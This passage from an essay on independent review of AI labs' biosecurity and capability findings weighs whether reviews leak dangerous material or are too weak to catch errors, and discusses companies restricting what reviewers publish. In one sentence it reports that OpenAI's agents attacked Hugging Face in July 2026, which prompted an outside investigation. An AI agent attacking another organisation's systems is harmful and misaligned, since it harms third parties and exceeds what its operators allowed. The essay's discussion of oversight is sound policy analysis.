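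This objection, like the case for secrecy, is much stronger for transcripts and lists of dangerous questions than for the success rates in an uplift study. The secure system that Bloomfield and colleagues describe would reduce the risk for participants' records, because no reviewer would keep a copy.

The opposite objection is that these reviews are too weak to expose an error. After OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated. Mother Jones reports that they had six days on site in all and so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' results often missed key details or were wrong. More access would not have solved that problem without more time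 and people.

Companies also have ways to limit a review without openly refusing it. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, and that Anthropic had since become more flexible. Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Any of these could be a good reason, but outsiders would struggle to tell when a company was using one as an excuse.

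Weakness is the more serious of the two objections for AI-bio findings at present, because the only named biology reviewer, SecureBio, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic could fix this by giving SecureBio the terms it has already given METR, with a narrow right to redact dangerous details. It could also let SecureBio bring in university biologists of its choice, who could compare Anthropic's private evidence with the open trials. They would need no clearances, so foreign scientists could take part.
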